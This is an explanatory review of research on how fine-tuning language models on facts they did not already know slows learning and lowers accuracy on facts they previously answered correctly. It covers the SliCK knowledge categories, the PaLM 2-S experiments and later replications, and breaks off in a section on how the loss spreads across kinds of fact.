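# Side effects of teaching a language model new facts: hallucination and priming

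## How a model stores and is taught facts, and when a fact counts as new

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge during the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to continue enormous amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions, suits a particular line of work or has more recent information. When the examples contain facts the model did not know, fine-tuning has two side effects, hallucination and priming. The model learns the new facts slowly, and as it learns them it starts to give wrong answers to some questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers count these errors as hallucinations. Priming means that a word from a newly learned text becomes more probable in unrelated contexts.

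Hallucination and priming are both changes in the probabilities a model gives to words, and both depend on what the model knew beforehand. So it helps to know how training changes a model and how to tell whether a fact is new to it, which is harder than it sounds.

### Training, one token at a time

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. To write an answer, the model can take the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used for random drawing. A temperature of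 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values favour the likely tokens more strongly, and 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text and looks up the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. The gradient of the loss shows which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. One gradient step moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and the learning rate sets how far. An improbable token changes the weights much more than an expected one, which barely changes them. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, a gradient step can also change its predictions on text that wasn't part of the training example.

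Pre-training consists of a huge number of such steps on a large and varied body of text. Continued pre-training uses the same method on new documents, often to add recent knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a desired response, such as a question and its answer. It usually goes over the same small set several times, and each pass is called an epoch.

Instruction fine-tuning is meant to teach a manner of answering, but it can also introduce new facts, because good answers contain facts and their writers rarely check them against what the model knows. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes the sources of some common datasets. LIMA has about a thousand instruction-response pairs, taken largely from websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The answers in Alpaca, some 52,000 in the cleaned version, were written by another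 language model and so draw on that model's knowledge. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) point to a LIMA response that cites a 2009 paper by Klämbt on the migration of glial cells, which a model is unlikely to have learned well in pre-training. Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that Meta's developers wanted post-training to make the model "know what it knows" rather than to add knowledge, so they drew questions from the pre-training text and trained the model to refuse those it kept getting wrong.

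### Where a fact sits in the model

To count facts, researchers usually represent each one as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, located in, France). A template turns the triplet into a question ("Where is Paris located?") with the object as the answer. In closed-book question answering, the model has no documents or search engine, so a correct answer has to come from its weights or a lucky guess. Much of the work on new facts uses EntityQuestions, a collection of such questions built from the Wikidata database.

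How the weights hold a fact is only partly understood. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noticed that the arithmetic of a feed-forward layer is almost that of a lookup table:

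FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector that represents the text so far. The layer compares x with each row of the matrix K, called a key, and f sets negative matches to zero. The stronger the match, the more of the corresponding row of V, called a value, goes into the output. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs per layer, the researchers sampled 160 keys and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to fragments ending in the word "substitutes". Some values favoured the token that actually followed the pattern, but only in the upper layers. Facts also don't each have their own slot, since a typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top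 prediction of every individual pair.

Later, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how a model retrieves a stored fact. They took prompts that two older models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked parts of the computation to see which mattered. Early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last position, where attention in the upper layers uses it to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's representation. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Roughly, feed-forward layers store facts and attention retrieves them, although attention often stored links between subjects and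 attributes too.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found attention heads they call "relation heads", which promote answers of the right kind largely regardless of the question's subject. These heads help to explain why a model that hasn't learned where a town is will still fluently name a place.

For reasoning about what new facts do to old ones, a simpler picture is enough. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the whole network as one associative memory. The key is now the model's internal representation of the subject, and the value is the direction in its output that stands for the answer. With k for a key and u for an answer's direction, the memory is a sum over all stored facts:

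W = Σ u kᵀ

Looking up a subject means multiplying W by the subject's key and taking the answer with the highest score. A gradient step on a new fact adds one more product to the same sum. This raises the new answer's score, lowers the score of what the model would have predicted instead, and stores the change under the new subject's key. The picture is an idealisation, because W describes how the network behaves and doesn't correspond to any particular matrix inside it.

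### Two things called hallucination

A model asked for the birthday of a little-known person may invent one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Most people use "hallucination" to mean this kind of guess about a fact the model never learned.

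In most fine-tuning experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before training. The model had the knowledge, and training damaged it or made it inaccessible. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for this research, uses this definition. So do Kaplan and colleagues, who call the loss factual forgetting. Hallucination also has causes unrelated to fine-tuning, including the statistics of pre-training and, as Kalai and colleagues argue, tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

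Gekhman and colleagues (2024) measured this second kind by accuracy on held-out questions, which do not appear in the fine-tuning data. They removed every overlap of subjects and objects between training and test, so a fact the model did not know before fine-tuning stays unknown afterward. If one fine-tuned model scores lower than another, the difference therefore comes mostly from questions about which the original model had some knowledge. This reasoning is sound, but "some knowledge" covers a wide range, as their test of knowledge shows.

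### The SliCK test

Any such experiment has to sort facts into known and unknown before training begins. Gekhman and colleagues do this with SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which asks the model about each fact many times, in slightly different ways, and counts the correct answers.

The researchers tested a base model, which had been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions, so they began each prompt with four solved questions about the same relation. The choice of examples can change the model's answer, so they used ten random sets of four. For each set they recorded one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per fact and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

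P_Correct is the fraction of correct answers, calculated separately for the ten greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones. These two fractions define four categories. The category shares are for PaLM 2-S, the Google model in the study, on EntityQuestions.

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Example question and reference answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
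| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

The location of Benedict is an example of an Unknown fact. The prompt lists four places with their locations, followed by the question "Where is Benedict located?" The greedy answers include Louisiana and New Mexico, and the sampled ones include Washington and Texas. These are all places, but none of the 170 answers is the correct one, Hubbard County, so the fractions of correct greedy and sampled answers are both zero. One correct answer among the 160 samples would have made the fact WeaklyKnown, and one among the ten greedy answers would have made it MaybeKnown.

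The matching is strict enough that "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County, would have counted as wrong in this example. The researchers checked 100 answers that had failed the exact match and found that 90 were truly wrong. The other ten were paraphrases of the correct answer, or were correct but more or less specific.

The test can also err in the opposite direction, because a lucky guess can make a fact count as Known. One correct answer in 170 tries is enough, and some kinds of fact are easy to guess. Fewer than 5% of the training facts about which country a place is in were classed as Unknown, compared with more than half of those about which music label represents an artist. There are few countries, and a place's name often indicates its country. WeaklyKnown must therefore include some facts that the model merely guessed. This category also complicates the count of hallucinations,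 because the model never gave the right greedy answer to these questions before fine-tuning, so a wrong one afterwards is hardly a loss. Kaplan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping only the two extremes, HighlyKnown and Unknown. They also use a smaller version of the test, with 20 runs of three solved examples each, so "Unknown" does not mean quite the same thing in every study.

Drawing 160 samples also cannot prove that a model never gives the right answer. If the model answers correctly 1% of the time and the samples are independent, there is about a 20% chance that none of the 160 is correct. If it answers correctly 0.1% of the time, that chance is about 85%.

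### How good is the label?

The categories can't be checked directly because there is no record of what a model truly knows. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) therefore checked them indirectly, reasoning that if a test fact is really unknown, the model should still get it wrong after fine-tuning on other facts. As expected, accuracy on Unknown test questions never rose above 3.2%, whichever category of facts the model had trained on.

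They compared SliCK with an alternative called P(True), in which the model is given a question with its reference answer and has to judge whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true", and facts that score below a chosen threshold are labelled unknown. With the threshold set so that both methods labelled a similar share of the test questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of the questions P(True) had labelled unknown than of those SliCK had. SliCK with fewer than ten prompts also did worse than the full version. The comparison was preliminary, and it rather favours SliCK, because it judges both methods by whether the model later produces the answer, and SliCK tests whether the model can produce answers, while P(True) tests whether it recognises them.

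Different methods of testing what a model knows can give very different verdicts. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting gaps in a model's knowledge, not including SliCK, on multiple-choice questions. Typing errors, extra spaces or a new order of the options changed the verdicts. In the worst case, two methods, one that asks the model for its confidence and one that adds a "none of the above" option, agreed on only 7% of the questions for the same model and data. SliCK's ten prompts average out some of this sensitivity, but they vary only the solved examples, not the wording of the question.

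Researchers could invent facts about people who do not exist, which would remove the need to test whether a model already knew them. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) considered inventing facts and decided against it. An invented subject with an invented answer is certainly new, but most new facts in real training data concern subjects the model has already encountered. For example, it may have learned about Barack Obama but not where he was born. Pairing a real subject with a false answer is worse, because if the model has already learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, teaching it that he was born in London overwrites a fact instead of adding one. Gekhman and colleagues also worried that made-up facts might behave differently, and Kaplan and colleagues confirmed this when they found that the harm done by invented places depends heavily on whether their names look like real ones. Invented facts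 are still valuable because researchers can control their content in ways they can't with real facts, but results from one kind of fact need to be checked on the other.

### Knowledge that a model does not voice

A deeper objection is that a model may store a fact but never output it, however often it is prompted, in which case it would be wrong to call the fact "unknown".

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions, on relations chosen because their answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. They then scored every candidate in several ways and defined knowledge as the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. Some scores used only the model's outputs, either its probability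 of generating the answer or P(True). Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether the answer is right. The probe detected more knowledge than any output-based score in every setting, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and none of its 1,000 samples was "Volvo Buses". Generation probability ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of eight pairs, P(True) did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight and scored "Volvo Buses" highest. SliCK, which uses exact matching and 160 samples, would almost certainly classify this fact as Unknown.

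In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. A preference for answers the model finds likely cannot explain this result. The probe could have learned such a preference, since its correct training examples were the model's own greedy answers, but that would have pushed these never-generated answers down the ranking. However, the study used only one phrasing of each question and only four relations, and its criterion is so strict that one mislabelled candidate can change the result for a question.

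Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They call a fact encoded if the model can complete it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They call it known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of which run backwards, giving the object and asking for the subject. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models at the time, had encoded 95–98% but could not directly recall 25–33%. Letting the models reason before they answered recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those not encoded. Direct questions therefore seem to miss much of what these models store. The standard for knowing is demanding, though, because a model that fails only the backwards questions is counted as not knowing the fact.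 All the facts also came from Wikipedia, where models perform best.

This undermines the label less for small models than for large ones. In the Gemma 3 family, 85% of the facts were missing altogether at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Kaplan and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for which many Unknown facts are probably absent. In larger models, "Unknown" will more often mean that the model has stored the fact but the question does not elicit it, and fine-tuning on such a fact may only make it retrievable. Similarly, a model that stops answering correctly during fine-tuning may have lost the fact or only the ability to retrieve it. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) deliberately count both as hallucination.

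## New facts are learned late, and learning them lowers accuracy on other questions

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how many questions a model stops answering correctly as it learns new facts, and when in training this happens. Several people had conjectured that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make things up, but they had offered more argument than experimental evidence. Real fine-tuning sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, so the researchers built sets that differed only in the share of facts that PaLM 2-S did not know.

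### One variable at a time

EntityQuestions has 24 relations. The researchers drew 12 at random for training and testing, and set aside the other 12 to test whether any harm reached kinds of question that never came up in training. They then dropped five of those 12 for being too similar to a training relation. For instance, questions about where a person died may draw on the same knowledge as questions about where the person was born. The remaining seven include who founded something, who owns it and who performed it.

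Every training set had 6,142 questions. The researchers chose this size so that they could fill a whole set from a single knowledge category. They set each relation's quota to the size of the smallest of its four SliCK categories. For example, the relation behind "Where is Benedict located?" has only 553 HighlyKnown facts, so its quota is 553.

Within that fixed size, they varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all and filled the rest with facts pooled from the three Known categories. They also kept the mix of relations constant, because otherwise a set with more new facts would also have had more questions about record labels and fewer about countries.

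Training changed all of the model's weights and ran for 50 epochs, or about 2,400 gradient steps. By the end, the model answered every training question correctly. The researchers measured accuracy on a separate development set after each epoch. It peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and they called this peak the early-stopping point. Most results compare the model at that point with the model after 50 epochs. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

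The test set has 10,481 questions on the 12 training relations. A third of the questions are Unknown, and the model can answer almost none of them. HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions together make up 49%, so accuracy in the low forties is a good score, and it is about the best any run reached.

### Known facts first

In this study, a model has "fitted" a training question once it answers it correctly. In every mixture that contained both Known and Unknown questions, PaLM 2-S had fitted most of the Known ones but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones by the early-stopping point. Over the following epochs, the fitted share of Unknown questions caught up with that of Known questions. Accuracy on the development set rose while the model was fitting Known questions, then fell as it fitted the Unknown ones.

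New facts take longer to learn, even though improbable answers cause larger weight updates, because the probability of an unknown answer has much further to rise and the other examples give it little help. The Known questions all train the model to do roughly the same thing, which is to answer briefly, in the right form, from what it has already stored. But the model has to memorise each Unknown fact separately, since learning where a town is doesn't help it learn a musician's birthplace. Kaplan and colleagues make the same distinction, treating accuracy on Known training facts as a measure of learning the task and accuracy on Unknown ones as a measure of learning facts.

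The difference in speed also appears with medical identifiers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 medical terms, for example that ataxia is HP:0001251 in a standard list of symptoms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. The model needed 2.9 epochs on average to learn an identifier if at least one of the 50 answers was right, and 11.4 if none was. About 30% of the terms with no right answers were still not learned when training ended after 20 epochs, while terms with at least five right answers took a single epoch. The right answers before training are unlikely to have been luck, because a string of seven digits is very hard to guess.

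### Removing the new facts

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, regardless of how long training lasted. The drop was small with early stopping but reached about 14 points after 50 epochs.

Accuracy may fall only because the model has fewer useful examples to learn from, since all the sets are the same size and a set with more Unknown facts has fewer Known ones. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown facts from each set and trained again on the rest. This left about 4,600 questions in the set that had been one quarter Unknown, and about 3,070 in the set that had been half Unknown.

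With early stopping, deleting the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. The model did as well when trained on 3,070 Known facts as on the same 3,070 plus an equal number of Unknown ones. The small drop in accuracy at this stage came from having fewer Known examples. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap widened with the share of Unknown facts. Models trained on the reduced sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the end of training.

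The order of learning explains both results. At the early-stopping point, the model has hardly begun to fit the Unknown facts, so they have had little effect on its accuracy on other questions. That accuracy falls later, when the model fits them. Long training alone does not seem to be the cause, since the model can go over Known facts 50 times with little loss of accuracy.

The reduced runs not only lacked new facts but also had less training, because a smaller set means fewer gradient steps in 50 epochs. Another run controls for this by using 6,142 MaybeKnown facts, which gave it as many steps as the runs on the full sets. Its accuracy went from 43.6% at early stopping to 43.2% after 50 epochs, a change too small to be statistically significant.

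These results all came from one model, and the researchers named this as the study's first limitation. Kaplan and colleagues have since repeated the comparison on models from two other families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on held-out HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two epochs. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy ended at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

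So the main finding holds well beyond PaLM. But Unknown facts may slightly lower accuracy even with early stopping. The small Qwen model peaked at 93%, two or three points below what it reached without any Unknown facts.

Early stopping avoids the loss of accuracy on other questions largely because the model has not yet learned the new facts. That is fine for a developer who only wants a certain style of answer, but it defeats the purpose of fine-tuning to update the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues add that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because each task can have a different best stopping point.

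### How much accuracy each fitted fact costs

To put a number on the damage, Gekhman and colleagues recorded three things after every epoch of every run: the test accuracy, the number of Known training facts the model had fitted (N_kn) and the number of Unknown ones (N_unk). They then fitted a linear regression, with |D| for the size of the training set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × N_kn/|D| − 8.3 × N_unk/|D|

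Accuracy is in percent. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). Fitting Known facts raises accuracy on other questions, and fitting Unknown facts lowers it by about as much.

For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% at early stopping (36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5). This assumes, as a slight idealisation, that the model has by then fitted all the Known facts and none of the Unknown ones. Once it has fitted the Unknown facts too, they subtract 8.3 × 0.5, and accuracy drops to 36.4%. The measured figures were 43.0% and 38.8%, so the formula puts both about 2.4 points too low but gets the 4.2-point fall almost exactly right. That fall is a net loss of about 440 correct answers on this test set. The test questions are only a small sample of what the model knows, so the total loss must be much larger.

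The paper's abstract describes the rise in hallucination as linear. That seems fair for mixtures near the middle, but it is less accurate at the extreme. For a set made up entirely of Unknown facts, the formula predicts a fall in accuracy of at most 8.3 points, from 36.9% to 28.6%. Measured accuracy fell 11.7 points, from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% after 50 epochs. The coefficients are best read as a summary of these runs.

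The regression results are also correlations. Successive epochs of one run are not independent observations, and in later epochs the number of fitted Unknown facts rises along with everything else that changes during long training. The regression alone cannot separate the effect of learning new facts from the effect of training for a long time. The causal claim rests on the runs without Unknown facts, which make it possible to separate the two.

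The researchers repeated the regression for the seven reserved relations, and the result was perhaps the least expected of the study:

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × N_kn/|D| − 3.0 × N_unk/|D|

On the reserved test set, R² is 0.95. Learning where unfamiliar places are, or who an unfamiliar singer records for, made the model worse at questions such as who founded a company, although nothing in training concerned founders. Accuracy on the reserved set fell by at most about 6 points, compared with 14 on the training relations. The reserved set has nearly the same proportions of HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as the main test set, so the smaller drop is not due to the model having fewer known facts to lose.

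This rules out the simplest explanation of the damage, that the model learns some wrong answers about locations and repeats them on other questions about locations. Something more general must also change. Gekhman and colleagues took the result as support for the idea that the model learns to answer without grounds. That is reasonable, but the harm would also spread if training disturbed weights that the model uses for every relation, so the result fits both explanations. The coefficient for Unknown facts is little more than a third of its value on the training relations, so much of the harm is limited to those relations.

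### Which facts do the damage

Pooling the "Known" questions hides large differences, so Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time, always with 6,142 questions, and once on all four in their natural proportions. The table gives percent accuracy on each part of the test set, first at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Trained on | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
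|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

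The most striking drop is in the fourth row, where accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8% after long training on Unknown facts alone. By the end, the model got nearly 1,100 of the 2,464 HighlyKnown questions in the test set wrong. In the other experiments, overall accuracy is only a proxy for hallucination. This drop is more direct evidence, because the model reliably answered these questions correctly before the training. HighlyKnown questions also account for most of the fall in overall accuracy. Weighted by share of the test set, they contribute 9.4 points and MaybeKnown questions contribute 4.2, while small gains in the other two categories offset 1.9, which gives the observed fall of 11.7 points.

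The researchers hand-checked failed matches only for answers given before fine-tuning, so a few of the later errors may be correct answers that are merely more or less specific than the reference. This could hardly explain a fall of 40 points. About 70% of the HighlyKnown facts in the test set belong to just three relations: the country a place is in, the country something comes from, and the capital of a place. The replication by Kaplan and colleagues used those three relations and one other, the language of a written work, because these had enough HighlyKnown facts. So the best-measured losses mostly involve facts about countries, which have few possible answers and may behave differently from facts about people.

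Training on WeaklyKnown facts to the end also lowered accuracy, from 95.0% to 73.5% on HighlyKnown facts and from 39.2% to 35.4% overall. The regression counts fitted WeaklyKnown facts as Known, so its coefficient of +7.3 for Known facts is an average over facts that help and facts that hurt. The boundary between old and new knowledge is therefore less sharp than the labels suggest. The damage seems to depend on how much the model has to change to produce the answer, and it still has to change a lot for a WeaklyKnown fact, which it never gives as its first choice.

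MaybeKnown facts made better training data than HighlyKnown ones. The model trained on HighlyKnown facts did very well on HighlyKnown questions but answered only 60.1% of the MaybeKnown ones correctly, whereas the model trained on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9% of them correctly and did almost as well on the HighlyKnown ones. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that a model must be trained on some MaybeKnown facts to retrieve such facts later. The training set doesn't have to consist only of these facts, since the natural mix did equally well at early stopping. But the natural mix also contains WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts, and the accuracy of the model trained on it fell from 43.5% to 41.8% with long training.

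Kaplan and colleagues also found that training on HighlyKnown facts alone preserved accuracy on other well-known facts, but accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions dropped to 4–5%, compared with about 14% when the training data also included Unknown facts. They tentatively suggest that the model learns to retrieve only facts that are easy to recall.

Training on MaybeKnown facts can also lower accuracy on other facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B only on MaybeKnown facts and then classified every fact again. Among facts outside the training set, 31% of the WeaklyKnown ones in Qwen2 and 43% in LLaMA3 became MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, but 21% of the HighlyKnown ones in Qwen2 and 14% in LLaMA3 fell to a lower category. Some of this movement is noise, because labels shift a little whenever anyone repeats the test. Drops below MaybeKnown are stronger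 evidence of lost accuracy, because they mean that none of the ten greedy answers was right any longer. This happened to 9% of HighlyKnown facts in Qwen2 but only 1% in LLaMA3.

### The same result by other routes

The PaLM study used only questions with short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues warned that their findings still needed testing on longer text, where it is harder to tell which examples contain a new fact or whether an answer agrees with the reference. They also left out the other kinds of task found in a normal instruction-tuning set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes the early studies for relying mainly on closed-book questions and mixing types of knowledge in training. Even so, two other studies from 2024 reached much the same conclusion with different methods.

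Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, sorted multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law by whether a base model could already answer them. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and three sizes of LLaMA-2 for three epochs on one group or the other, together with some general instruction data. On average, models trained on questions they could already answer scored 11 to 15 points higher than models trained on questions they got wrong, and the advantage extended to subjects outside the training data.

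Next, they took the questions the model got wrong and replaced the correct answers with the model's own wrong ones. Training on these false answers worked better than training on the true ones, by 5 to 10 points on average. In another test, they kept the true answers but put the necessary knowledge into the question, so the model could read it instead of memorising it. Overall accuracy rose by 4 to 9.5 points, depending on the model.

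These are large effects after only three epochs, but the comparison differs somewhat from the one with PaLM. A model always picks an answer to a multiple-choice question, so in many of these cases the training contradicted an answer the model preferred rather than supplying one it lacked. Mixtures of true answers the model had missed and false answers it believed often did better than the false answers alone, so complete agreement with the model's beliefs was not always best.

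Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied obscure facts instead of unknown ones. In their most careful test, they used only questions with the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them by the popularity of the subject. One half asked about subjects such as Chrysler, and the other about subjects few people look up. The two training sets had the same relations and answers, and differed only in how well the model was likely to know the facts. On test questions with other answers, Llama-7B scored 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half. On broader question sets, it scored 4 to 7 points higher after training on the popular half.

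The difference remained even though Ghosal and colleagues tuned early stopping separately for each training set. This is consistent with the PaLM results, where PaLM 2-S trained on Unknown facts also scored about 6 points lower at early stopping than PaLM 2-S trained on MaybeKnown ones. At that stage, adding Unknown facts to Known ones does not affect accuracy, but replacing Known facts with Unknown ones lowers it. Ghosal and colleagues also found that training on the popular half alone did as well as training on the whole set, or better, and that even a random half did much better than the obscure half.

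*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to doubt that a short training run is safe. The researchers sorted questions into five groups by how often the model completed the fact correctly, and trained five LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models for a single epoch each time. Moderately familiar facts again made the best training data. With 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored 57.5% after training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, and 45.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly. These scores weight the five groups of test questions equally, so they are not comparable with PaLM's. On relations outside the training data, the model scored 53.7% and 46.2%.

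Accuracy fell sooner than in the earlier work. All the models did best with just 240 examples, and more data tended to make them worse. For LLaMA-3-8B trained on facts it had never completed, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, although the model saw each example only once. The decline was steepest for unknown facts, but it also appeared with facts the models knew well, which had done almost no harm to PaLM in 50 epochs. Ye and colleagues used 8 examples per gradient step instead of 128 and trained only on relations to do with location. Either difference might explain the faster decline, but no experiment has yet separated their effects. Until one does, it is safer to monitor accuracy on held-out questions during training than to rely on any particular number of epochs.

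## How far the loss of accuracy spreads

PaLM 2-S lost the most accuracy on the relations in its training data, and less on relations that weren't in that data. Later experiments examine this spread in more detail, in other models and on tasks that require more than a short answer.

In the replication by Kaplan and colleagues on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts fell only when the training set included Unknown facts. The control run without Unknown facts had half as many examples, so it took half as many gradient steps per epoch. The smaller number of steps probably doesn't explain the result, because the control's accuracy showed no downward trend.

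In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts, which the model knows less well, fell from about 64% to 43%. In the control run it ended at about 60%, so the new facts account for roughly 17 of the 21 lost points. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 11 to 12 on HighlyKnown ones. Kaplan and colleagues think facts a model recalls only with some prompts are more fragile. PaLM 2-S fits this pattern after training on the natural mix of facts, but after training on Unknown facts alone it lost far more on HighlyKnown questions, so the composition of the training set also seems to matter.

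### One unfamiliar kind of fact

Kaplan and colleagues tested only the four relations they trained on. Dang, Hu and colleagues studied how the loss of accuracy spreads from one kind of fact to another in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them through continued pre-training on short biographies, reworded up to 50 times. They then used half of these 2,000 people for known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for held-out questions. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model until fine-tuning.

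The baseline model was trained only on known people. Four other runs used unknown people for one attribute and known people for the other three. In one run, for example, every training question about a major was about an unknown person. The table gives percent accuracy after three epochs, on held-out people and on 1,000 real questions from EntityQuestions.

| Attribute made unknown | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real questions |
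|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the swapped attribute fell by more than half in every run. On the other attributes it fell by only 1.5 points on average, probably because the training data still contained known examples of each. The training data had no such examples for the real questions, and accuracy on them fell by 3.5 points, about a sixth of the baseline's low accuracy.

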